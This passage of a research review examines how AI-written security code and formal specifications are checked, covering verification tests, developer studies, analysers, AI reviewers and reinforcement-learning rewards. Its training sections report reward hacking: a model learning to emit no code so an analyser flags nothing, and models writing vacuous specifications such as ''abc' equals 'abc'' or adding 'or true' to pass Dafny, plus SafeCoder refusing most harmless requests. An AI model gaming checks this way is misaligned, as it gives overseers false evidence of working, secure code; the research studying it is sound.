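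Passing the available examples is still weak evidence that a contract is right. Of the 4,749 accepted programs that passed every available example, Verus proved only 63.2% equivalent to their references. The rest were not necessarily defective, since many may have had stronger contracts or contracts that Verus could not compare.

### Tests that use only the contract

Faria and colleagues used another check that Dafny offers. A test assertion states what a result should be, such as "the largest number in [5, 3, 7] is 7". Normally, a computer checks the assertion by running the program and comparing the results. Dafny can instead try to prove it without running anything, using only the method's contract and not its code.

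From the contract "result ≥ 0", Dafny can prove that the answer is not negative but not that it is 7, so the test fails and exposes the weak specification. This works even if the code is correct. Running the same test would then show nothing wrong, because an ordinary test checks the code and not the contract.

One program in the study searches an array and returns the position of a value, or −1 if the value is absent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract that described both cases but did not exclude numbers below −1. The code met this contract, but none of the test assertions passed, because the contract also allowed answers such as −5.

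The researchers examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts by hand, leaving out syntax errors and timeouts. In seven, the code met its contract, so a verifier would have accepted it without the tests, but the tests failed because a postcondition was weak or missing.

Faria and colleagues conclude that the tests exposed every specification defect in their 110 programs, but four edge cases required an extra kind of test. One contract had a postcondition that was too strong, and three had preconditions that allowed inputs the description excluded. To expose these, the researchers added statements that Dafny should fail to prove or calls that it should reject. If Dafny accepted one, the contract was wrong. Claude corrected all four after receiving the resulting error messages.

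In the search program, for example, the value 3 appears at both ends of the array [3, 2, 1, 3]. The description allows either position, so Dafny should not be able to prove that the answer is always the first position. An overly strong contract made that proof possible. The code returned the first position, so the contract was true of this program, but it would have ruled out other correct programs.

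The four exceptions were fairly harmless. In one, the description required a non-empty array and the contract did not, but the code handled an empty array safely. The result is still good evidence for this kind of testing, although the programs were short and the researchers prepared the tests carefully. Tests can reveal that a contract omits a requirement only if at least one of them covers that requirement.

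### When the missing requirement is about security

Security requirements are easy to leave out of a specification that describes only what a program should do for its user. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026), a study of AI-written hardware code, gives this problem a formal definition. For each known weakness, it lists the obligations that a design must meet to avoid it. A specification is security-incomplete for that weakness if at least one of the obligations does not follow from it:

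Incomplete(s, w) ⇔ there is an obligation o in O(w) that s does not imply

Here s is the specification, w is the weakness, and O(w) is the set of obligations for avoiding w. A specification can imply an obligation without mentioning security. For example, CWE-226 covers sensitive data left in a resource that is about to be reused, and a rule that a buffer must read as zero when an operation ends implies one of the obligations for avoiding it.

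By this definition, the specification "decrypting an encrypted message returns the original" is security-incomplete for nonce reuse, because it doesn't require separate encryptions under the same key to use different nonces.

Researchers need tasks with explicit security obligations to measure such gaps. Existing benchmarks for AI-written hardware code check whether a design works but not whether it is secure, so *Unsaid, Unsafe?* introduces a security benchmark built from real chip designs. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a related approach for distributed systems, in which an auditing tool derives security properties from the written specification before it reads the code. The paper also cites earlier work showing that even formal specifications can miss security properties people would expect.

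A proof of a security property can be meaningless. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, explains that a property can hold vacuously because part of it has no bearing on how the design behaves. For example, a property might require a chip to hide its secret key whenever it enters debug mode. If the chip in the formal model can never enter debug mode, the property is true whatever the rest of the design does, just as a secrecy lemma is true of a protocol that never runs. Such a result usually points to a weak, trivial or incorrect specification.

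*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a wrong specification in real security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for formal verification. One program implemented FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes and packs the bits of a message into numbers called coefficients. The agent's code always put two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest size.

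The verifier proved that the code had no run-time errors, and the smallest size also passed its test vectors, which are published inputs with known correct outputs. The proof could not detect the mistake, and neither could tests of the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes revealed it. The mistake made the program depart from the standard, but that does not necessarily give an attacker a way in.

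## What review catches

Published test vectors exposed the FrodoKEM mistake because they supply the right output for every size. Most AI-written code has no such reference, so finding a known flaw depends on review by the developer, an automatic analyser or an AI model.

### Developers who use an assistant

A developer who accepts a suggestion from an AI assistant has already reviewed it, however briefly. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) examined how well people do this. The researchers gave 47 participants, mostly students, five short security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how many in each group wrote a fully secure answer.

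| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text, in C | 21% | 14% |

In the encryption task, the assistant gave one participant code that used an authenticated cipher but returned the encrypted message without its authentication tag, the value that lets the recipient detect changes. The participant assumed no tag was needed. In the signing task, another participant wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted an insecure program.

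The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The results for the database task are also inconsistent. In the text, 36% of the assistant group and 7% of the other group wrote code open to SQL injection, a significant difference. But in a table the second figure is 21%, and only that figure brings the group's total to about 100%. With 21%, the difference would not be significant.

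On every task, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. Those who trusted the assistant more tended to give less secure answers. In the file task, participants with insecure answers gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those with secure answers. One participant explained, "Yes I trust [the AI], it used library functions." Of the secure answers, 87% differed considerably from anything the assistant had written, so the participants who gave them had usually changed its code.

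#### Professionals with a newer assistant

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, who had earlier tested ChatGPT on Java security interfaces, ran a similar experiment with professionals in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026). They recruited 44 developers through a freelancing website. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the other was to connect an application to a Gmail account through OAuth. The participants knew that the researchers would assess security.

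No participant wrote a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot. No program for the connection task checked that the server's certificate belonged to the right server, and every OAuth program lacked PKCE, the protection that attackers could skip in Cloudflare's library. Copilot's main effect on the OAuth task was to produce more working programs with the same safeguards missing. With Copilot, 20 of 22 participants got the program working, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

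Participants rated the security of their own work after each task and called it insecure in only 11 of 88 ratings. Eight of those 11 came from people working without Copilot and three from people using it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment confirms that developers overestimate the security of their code, but it does not show that an assistant makes this worse. Current assistants might give people better code to review than GPT-4o did.

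Developers who say they are cautious about AI do not necessarily act cautiously. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that most participants said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet none of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompt during an observed coding session, and only two noticed a security problem that nobody had pointed out.

None of these experiments compared a polished version of a flawed program with a plain one, so they cannot show whether reviewers missed flaws because of the polish or because they lacked knowledge. Specialist knowledge helps, but Cloudflare's experts still missed the late check of the return address.

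### Analysers built for cryptography

A static analyser applies the same rules to every file, whether or not the developer suspects a problem, but the rules have to fit the code. In the Rust tests by Elsayed and colleagues, the general analyser CodeQL missed both critical weaknesses that a purpose-built analyser found.

Specialised analysers can also miss most real mistakes. *Explorng* [sic] *Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs* (2024) tested five language models as detectors, on both prepared samples and real projects. Its companion page, *Usability Study*, reports that two older tools found few of 47 confirmed misuses from real projects. CryptoGuard found three, and LICMA, which checks Python and has only six rules, found two. The page reports a much better result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 had apparently found the 47 misuses in the first place, which would bias the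 comparison in its favour.

#### CRYPTBARA

*CRYPTBARA* (Cho, Yu and Woo, 2025) combines the two approaches for Python. The system first finds calls to common cryptographic functions and traces where their inputs come from, such as a key set in another function. It then gives a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the code, the trace and 11 rules, such as a ban on fixed starting values. The system runs the model five times to check whether the code breaks a rule and takes the majority verdict.

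Cho and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's reports that are right) and recall (the share of real misuses that it finds).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A tool that flags every file has perfect recall but poor precision when most files are safe.

| Test files | Misuses found | Misuses missed | False alarms | F1 | F1 of the best older tool |
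|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared benchmark, 96 flawed and 540 safe | 94 | 2 | 7 | 95.43% | 73.68% |
| Real projects, 26 flawed and 21 safe | 21 | 5 | 3 | 84% | 70.59% |

On the benchmark, CRYPTBARA found all 48 weak algorithms, all 24 problems with keys or randomness, and 22 of 24 bad parameters, such as fixed starting values. On the real files, it found seven of eight weak algorithms but only 11 of 15 problems with keys or randomness. Cryptolation, an older analyser that uses no language model, found 13 of those 15.

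CRYPTBARA missed seven misuses across the two tests, all of which fell outside its 11 rules. The rules also contributed more to its accuracy than the trace did. On the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.83% with neither, 79.75% with only the trace and 92.71% with only the rules. The method therefore works well for documented mistakes that someone has turned into a rule, but gives little assurance about other mistakes.

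#### Why a benchmark score may not carry over

Precision depends on how common misuse is. If 50 of a project's 1,000 files contained a misuse, then at the rates measured on the real files, CRYPTBARA would find about 40 of them and raise about 136 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in four would be correct. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because many of the safe test files were repaired versions of flawed ones, which are harder to distinguish from flawed code than ordinary safe files are. The estimate is also very rough because it is based on only 21 safe files.

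The benchmark mostly contains short pieces of code, whereas keys and starting values in a real project may pass through many functions. Cho and colleagues also left out benchmark cases unrelated to cryptographic functions, which is reasonable for a specialised tool, but the score does not measure performance on those cases.

Researchers ran CRYPTBARA on popular Python projects, and it flagged 172 possible misuses in 34 of them. They reviewed these by hand and reported 22 that they thought attackers might be able to exploit. By August 2025, developers had fixed four, were discussing 11, and considered the other seven too minor to fix. The paper gives no count of false alarms among the remaining 150.

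One of the four repairs involved an outdated rule. The program repeated a password calculation 100,000 times, the minimum under CRYPTBARA's rule, but current guidance for that method recommends at least 600,000. The language model flagged the program even though it was instructed to consider only rule violations.

The choice of benchmark can change which kind of tool looks better. In *Beyond Rules*, Masood and Martin (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini beat static analysers on two sets of cryptographic misuses but did worse on a third. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Static Tools* (2024), lists the analysers as CryptoGuard, CogniCrypt and Snyk Code.

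### AI models as reviewers of finished code

A model that reviews code without a list of rules can look for any kind of mistake, but it may also approve bad code or reject good code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models as reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The code came from agents that had worked through long series of requests on real software projects. The study paired each wrong solution with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers saw one solution at a time, without knowing which model had written it.

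The reviewing models judged 53% of the solutions correctly, and guessing would have given about 50%. The four Claude models and the three Chinese models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model judged both solutions correctly in more than 19% of pairs.

These were ordinary programming mistakes, not specifically security flaws, and they were difficult cases because an agent had already submitted each wrong solution as finished. The result is still a useful check on tests that contain only flawed code, such as the self-review in *Broken by Default*, where a reviewer could have scored perfectly by calling every program vulnerable.

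AI models do find serious flaws in real software. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them severe. Models can do this and still do poorly in the paired test, because a search succeeds if it finds some real flaws that people can confirm, while approving a program requires confidence that it has none of the flaws that matter.

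#### The same model or a different one

A model might overlook a mistake in its own work for the same reason it made the mistake. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, concedes this risk for models from the same family. It recommends having several agents, possibly using different models, review the code and requiring them to agree.

Song (2026) tested part of this idea in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 documents and programs, and each contained five planted errors. The reviewers were the same Claude model in a new conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two older Gemini models from Google. The table shows the average share of the 150 errors that two reviews together found.

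| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 42.7% |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 56.7% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Of all the errors that either found, both found 41.2%. Two separate reviews by Claude overlapped more, at 52.2%, as one would expect if a model tends to miss the same errors each time.

One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain over two reviews by Claude may have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than from mixing models. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model is not enough on its own to improve review.

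Starting a new conversation did not clearly help either. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the one where it had written the work, a difference that could be due to chance. Only ten of the 30 items were program code, and possibly few of the planted errors concerned security. Song discarded one set of Claude's reviews after finding that most of its text appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The records of Claude's other reviews could not be fully verified.

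*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering multiple-choice questions tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. Choosing a reviewing model from another developer may therefore reduce shared mistakes, but this advantage could shrink as models improve.

The value of self-review also depends on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude and Codex each reviewed their own drafts, with opposite outcomes. The paper's most plausible explanation is that one model had already checked its work while writing, so there was little left for a review to find.

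### Explanations, reputations and earlier verdicts

A reviewer may react to the text accompanying the code as well as to the code. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models identical programs and changed only that text. They attributed each program to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, worded the task in a reassuring or alarming way, or said that an earlier analysis had found the program safe or vulnerable.

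Every model changed some of its verdicts. The researchers measured susceptibility by how much detection and false-alarm rates changed between the reassuring text and the alarming one. Susceptibility averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. Verdicts on flaws that require understanding what the program does were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as verdicts on flaws with a recognisable pattern. This is a particular concern for missing checks, which leave no suspicious line to recognise.

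The alarming text made the models flag more programs, both safe and vulnerable, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. They often called a program vulnerable without identifying the real flaw. A few models reacted the opposite way to reputation or an earlier verdict. The setup may have exaggerated the effect, because the models were limited to ten words when explaining each verdict.

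*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment with 100 samples in which misleading code comments made no significant difference to the most advanced models. It also cites work in which removing unverifiable comments protected reviewers better than telling them to be suspicious. A cautious review would therefore start with the code and the written requirements, then consider the author's explanation and earlier scan results.

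There is less direct evidence on the effect of a polished explanation. Author reputation is the closest of the three cues, but a job title gives a reviewer no argument to assess. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) shows that a model's explanation can be right when its verdict is wrong. Models updated programs from Python 2 to Python 3 and then judged whether the programs still behaved the same way. The two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently. Several models described this difference correctly but then judged that their program's behaviour had not changed, although the division had changed it.

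Self-review caught about 68% of these silent changes across all models, but results varied widely by model. One model approved all its own errors, while the model that made the most errors caught all of them. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which models correctly called code vulnerable but gave invented or uncheckable reasons. Neither a good explanation nor a correct verdict guarantees the other, so a reviewer needs to check the claim against the code.

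### Asking the assistant to check again

Asking an AI assistant to check its code again takes little effort and can add safeguards. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had five assistants build a small website with a login page. The assistants were Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex, and GitHub Copilot with each of two versions of Claude Sonnet. The first request did not mention security, the second added only the word "secure", and the third included a summary of login guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The fourth asked the assistants to compare their earlier code with the guidelines, list what was missing and add it.

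The researchers inspected the code and attacked the running websites. The table shows how many of the five assistants included each protection in their program.

| Protection | Basic request | "Secure" added | NIST guidelines | After self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping user text separate from database commands | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Locking an account after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ending a session after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
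| Blocking requests forged by another website | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the improvement came from the guidelines, not the extra round of review. The guidelines covered failed logins and inactivity, and after self-review every assistant included both protections. The guidelines did not mention forged requests, and self-review added no protection against them. CIPHER showed the same pattern.

Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated prompting is "strictly required" for a comprehensive defence. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment that apparently produced one program for each assistant and prompt. For two of the protections in the table, self-review raised the number of assistants that included the protection by only one. They also based much of their checklist on the same guidelines they gave the assistants, so the result does not show how many flaws remained that the checklist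 didn't cover.

A more general request had mixed results. After the experiment with professional developers, Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 of the saved conversations, asked Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices", and checked which mistakes it had fixed.

| Mistake | Result of the review request |
|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified encryption protocol | Fixed in 13 of 14 cases |
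| Accepting any certificate | Fixed in the only case |
| Not checking that the certificate belongs to the server | Fixed in 42% of cases |
| Missing PKCE and other OAuth checks | Never fixed or mentioned |

Copilot was good at replacing an insecure setting already in the code. It was much worse at adding a missing check, and it failed completely when the check applied to the whole OAuth exchange.

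#### Outside evidence that something is wrong

A second round helps more if it brings new information. Cuadron and Gupta tested agents on series of 20 consecutive requests on the same project, each building on the agent's earlier work. On their own, the agents finished an average of 51% of these series with every test passing. When the researchers told an agent whenever a request failed verification, and allowed one repair, the average rose to 59%. Giving an agent a fresh start on the same code without this message did not help.

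When told only that their code was wrong, agents repaired just a third to a half of their mistakes. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once worked about as well as saying three times that the code was wrong. With repairs, the share of series in which an agent broke something that had worked before rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, so the old tests have to run again after every repair.

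When the researchers rejected correct work at random, it still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. A reviewer who suspects a flaw can therefore ask for a repair with little risk, as long as acceptance depends on something other than the model's own opinion.

### Which check fits which flaw

The best evidence supports checking for a missing protocol check by writing down the requirement and then attacking the finished program to see whether it enforces it. General requests for a review are much less reliable, as the OAuth results show. Reviewers can look for weaknesses in a specification using test assertions and answers known to be wrong.

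Another way to check a specification is to have a model write it twice, in two different formal languages, and compare the meanings. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined pairs in which both specifications were wrong. When both were in the same language, they made the same mistake in 25.2% of pairs on one set of programming problems and 10.1% on another. With two languages, the shares fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Comparison would reveal a disagreement in most of these pairs but miss the shared mistakes, which using a second language reduces only modestly.

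Checking for a wrong attacker model, such as a protocol analysis that leaves out dishonest users, has the least evidence behind it. MASTA's deliberate flaws were in the protocols, so its results do not show whether anyone would notice a mistake in the description of the attacker. Experts can compare that description with a written list of assumptions, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often this works. Experts can overlook such a mistake for a long time. Lowe's attack came seventeen years after Needham and Schroeder's protocol.

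| Flaw | Check with the best evidence | Measured result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | Cryptographic analyser with explicit rules | Cho and colleagues found 48 of 48 in a benchmark and 7 of 8 in real files | A sound algorithm used for the wrong purpose |
| Reused nonce | Analyser with a rule for reuse | Elsayed and colleagues' tool found a case that CodeQL missed | Reuse across files or after a restart |
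| Missing protocol check | Written requirement and an attack test | Success of the DNS letter-case attack fell from 100% to 34% | Checks that nobody listed |
| Weak specification | Test assertions and known wrong answers | Wrong answers exposed 80% of artificially weakened postconditions | Requirements that no example covers |
| Wrong attacker model | Expert comparison with written assumptions | None found | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

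## What training signals reward and miss

Training could lead models to write fewer flaws for review to catch, but a model learns whatever its training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a model writes four encryption programs. The first uses a fresh nonce for each message, the second reuses one, and the other two do not run. A program earns one point for passing functional tests, so the first two earn 1 and the others earn 0. A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), turns each reward into an advantage:

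advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The secure program and the one with the repeated nonce both get +1, and the two broken programs get −1. The training therefore encourages nonce reuse as strongly as it encourages the correct design. If all four programs had passed the tests, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the task, even if only one program was secure.

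A security test can separate the two working programs. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) awards 1 for passing both functional and security tests, 0.5 for passing only the functional ones and −0.5 for failing both. The four programs would earn 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, an average of 0.125. The working but insecure program is still above average, so the training encourages it, though less than the secure one. It would fall below average if all four programs worked and one was secure.

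| Signal | What it rewards | How an insecure program can earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Right results on the inputs tried | No test depends on the missing safeguard |
| Analyser warnings | Code without patterns the analyser recognises | The flaw is outside the analyser's rules |
| Attacks | Withstanding the attacks tried | A different attack would succeed |
| Verifier acceptance | Code that provably meets its specification | The specification requires very little |
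| Comparison with a reference | A specification at least as strong as the reference | The reference omits the security requirement |

### Analyser warnings

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that cited the relevant security rules, then applied reinforcement learning with Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru as a reward. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the model learned to write no code, because the analyser then had nothing to flag. *PurpCode* then gave the full reward only to answers that contained code and passed the check. A refusal without code still earned 0.8, since the model also had to learn to refuse malicious requests.

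The effect on a 14-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the test. On CodeLMSec, which checks code for security flaws with the analyser CodeQL, the share of code rated secure rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On the Python part of CWEval, which also checks whether the program works, the score rose only from 48% to 52%. All the CWEval scores in that comparison are multiples of 4%, which suggests that there were 25 tasks and the gain was one task.

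Results for SafeCoder, an older method, show how misleading an analyser's score can be. In the same comparison, it reached 97.9% on CodeLMSec, but its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%. In a test of excessive refusal, it answered only 26.3% of the harmless requests, down from 90.1% before training. PurpCode answered 97.9% of them, so refusals do not explain PurpCode's high score.

An analyser cannot reward a safeguard that it has no rule for. CodeGuru has 131 documented checks for Python, while Liu and colleagues count 943 entries in MITRE's catalogue. An analyser may also find no problems at all. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined a functional reward with an analyser-based one, but the analyser reported nothing in the small evaluation, which therefore could not show whether the security reward had helped.

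Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyser with a language model trained to judge whether code has a particular weakness. They argue that analysers were too slow for this kind of training and that many need code that compiles. On four test collections, about 41% of the model's alarms were false, and it missed about 19% of the vulnerable samples.

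The SecCoderX system does not run functional tests during training. It rewards secure programs more if their length and structure resemble the original model's answer. This discourages empty programs, but it also favours small repairs, even though a design flaw may need a larger rewrite.

### Pairs of vulnerable and repaired code

A model can also learn from pairs of programs. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) combined ordinary programming requests with situations likely to cause a known weakness. The model being trained answered these requests, and a static analyser picked out the vulnerable answers. The model then repaired them after being told what was wrong. If the analyser found no problem in the repair, the two versions became a training pair, and training made the repaired version more likely relative to the vulnerable one.

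Training only on such pairs could teach a model to add the same safeguard everywhere, even where it breaks the program. The researchers therefore added pairs in which the ordinary answer to an ordinary request was preferable to the security repair. In one experiment, the model trained with only a tenth of these extra pairs would have looked best by vulnerability rate alone. Its vulnerability rate fell to 5.9%, but it solved only 15.3% of general programming tasks, down from 42.8% before training. With 70% of the extra pairs, the vulnerability rate was 25.6% and the model solved 45.1% of the tasks.

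In the main experiment, ProSec cut CodeLlama 7B's vulnerability rate from 52.0% to 26.0%, and the model's general programming scores improved. But the researchers used static analysis both to choose the training pairs and to score the result, so some of the gain may reflect what that kind of tool detects.

Outside tests of ProSec gave conflicting results. Wu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's functional score on CWEval fell from 42.5% to 27.4% after ProSec training. Its first-attempt score on HumanEval+, a general programming benchmark, stayed at 26.0%, so that benchmark did not show the loss on security tasks. Liu and colleagues, using a larger Qwen model, found that ProSec raised the share of working and secure programs on CWEval from 48% to 56%. The difference may come from the models, so neither result settles whether ProSec generally makes models worse at writing working code.

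### Security tests and security reasoning

SecureVibe trains coding agents rather than models that write a single answer. Wang and colleagues first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks where both had produced working code. The Qwen agent, which was less secure, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it. The security gap tended to be larger on tasks where the two agents differed more in planning (correlation 0.50) and in writing safeguards (0.65), but it was only weakly correlated with differences in testing (0.19).

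Training Qwen on examples of ordinary coding, coding with security guidance, identifying security requirements and writing security tests led it to produce more secure code than training it on a similar number of examples without the planning and testing tasks. Training only on successful secure solutions improved functionality but did not reliably improve security. It may be hard to tell from a finished solution which of its many steps prevented the attack.

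Next, they compared two ways to continue the training. One was reinforcement learning with the rewards described earlier. In the other, the same model acted as teacher and student. Only the teacher received a hint about the weakness, and the student learned to imitate its word choices. On held-out tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share of working programs by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original model. The hints raised the share that were both working and secure by 8.2 points, but they sometimes made the model neglect functionality.

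Both methods are only as good as the security information they rely on. For example, an agent trained with reinforcement learning could block the tested input but leave another route of attack open.

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) obtained gains without reinforcement learning. It selected 1,327 ordinary programming tasks in which a security weakness could occur, and prompted a teacher model, DeepSeek R1, to list possible CWE entries, consider each one and revise its code. It then trained other models on the teacher's reasoning and solutions without the prompt, so that they would reason about security by default.

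The study judged the results with attacks and functional tests. QwQ 32B's share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 14 percentage points on CWEval, and from about 18% to 22% on the harder BaxBench. The study also tested PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model on CWEval. Of that model's working programs, 64.1% were secure, but only 30.9% of all its programs were both working and secure. PurpCode had concentrated on Python, while CWEval includes other languages.

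| Training and model | Security measure | Before and after | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | Working and secure, CWEval Python | 48.0% to 52.0% | 79.9% to 82.4% (HumanEval+) |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeLlama 7B | No weakness detected | 48.0% to 74.0% | 34.5% to 39.9% (MXEval) |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | Secure, weighted by functionality | 32.5% to 35.8% | 79.9% to 82.7% (HumanEval+) |
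| Wang and colleagues (SecPI), QwQ 32B | Working and secure, CWEval | 48.2% to 62.2% | Changes from −6.8% to +2% across four models (LiveCodeBench) |

The largest gain in the table is on the only measure that doesn't test whether the code works. Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the scores measures cryptography or protocol design separately.

### Weaknesses absent from the training

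If a model has only memorised repairs, it should not improve on kinds of weakness left out of its training. In the SecPI experiments, Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B only on injection weaknesses and tested it on memory errors. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 8.9 percentage points according to their table, or 9.9 according to their abstract. Training on memory errors also improved results on injection.

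The table has a labelling problem, however. It gives 73.3% as the share of all programs that were working and secure, and 51.3% as the share of working programs that were secure, but the first figure cannot exceed the second. Both measures improved, so the gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

SecureVibe's gains also extended to CWE categories missing from its additional training data. In these categories, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 11.5 points on SusVibes, which uses real projects, and by 7.1 points on BaxBench. The original model had probably already read about many of these weaknesses. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that models already have much of the necessary knowledge and that a suitable reward can bring it out.

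The evidence in *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) is less clear. After training on 110 kinds of weakness, CodeLlama 7B produced 27 vulnerabilities in a test covering 40 kinds, compared with 50 after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper calls this generalisation to unseen weaknesses, but lists this broad would overlap unless the researchers had removed the shared entries.

A model that improves on new categories of flaws still produces many of them. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compared several forms of training and prompting, and none consistently eliminated weaknesses across models and situations.

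### Verifier acceptance as a reward

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, used a verifier to train models to write specifications. The models had to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants to Dafny programs that lacked them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications, and Dafny accepted them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples, then used another 4,500 for reinforcement learning.

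The first reward was for specifications that had valid syntax and that Dafny accepted. The models learned to leave out conditions that were hard to prove and to add ones that were always true. One specification stated that "abc" equals "abc". Another contained a claim about every item in a list, followed by "or true", which made the claim meaningless.

The researchers therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Dafny has to prove nearly the same implications as in VerusEval's soundness check, where P₀ and Q₀ belong to the reference:

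P₀ ⇒ P and P₀ ⇒ (Q ⇒ Q₀)

The only difference is that Dafny compares the postconditions just for inputs the reference covers. The generated specification may be stronger than the reference, so the model can improve on it. The reward for acceptance by Dafny remained, which matters because an impossible postcondition would pass the second comparison.

The table gives results for 512 held-out programs. "Strong" means at least as strong as the reference.

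| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Acceptance reward | Reference reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% accepted, 18.0% strong | 92.8% accepted, 20.7% strong | 65.8% accepted, 30.1% strong |
| 3 billion | 48.0% accepted, 26.6% strong | 85.2% accepted, 30.7% strong | 75.0% accepted, 44.7% strong |
| 14 billion | 62.9% accepted, 34.2% strong | 92.6% accepted, 37.3% strong | 85.9% accepted, 55.3% strong |

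When models were trained with only the acceptance reward, the smallest matched the largest on acceptance but wrote far fewer strong specifications, so acceptance was no longer a useful measure of ability. Adding the reference reward lowered acceptance but produced many more strong specifications.

The gains partly carried over to harder programs that combine several functions. On 300 of these, the largest model wrote strong specifications in 7.7% of attempts, up from 4.7%.

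#### A specification that looked stronger

One program searches a grid for the letter "p" and returns its position. The model trained only for acceptance wrote a specification that guaranteed little more than a position within or just outside the grid. The model trained with the reference reward specified that (−1, −1) means there is no "p", and that if neither coordinate is −1, the position contains a "p".

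Yan and colleagues call the generated specification strictly stronger than the reference, which covers only grids that contain the letter. As printed, however, its two conditions allow a result such as (−1, 2), with only one coordinate equal to −1, which the reference forbids. The automatic comparison may have missed this because it took place inside the program, which perhaps never returns such a result. A different program could return one and still meet the generated specification.

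#### The 115 failures

The researchers also examined 115 failures of the 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning.

| Problem | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak specification | 60 | 52.2% |
| Specification that Dafny could not verify | 51 | 44.3% |
| Trivial specification | 4 | 3.5% |

These are shares of the failures examined, not of everything the model wrote. They suggest that the reference reward had nearly eliminated specifications that constrain nothing, and that the main problem was now specifications that constrain too little. The "weak" group is somewhat mixed, because it includes cases where the comparison itself failed to parse.

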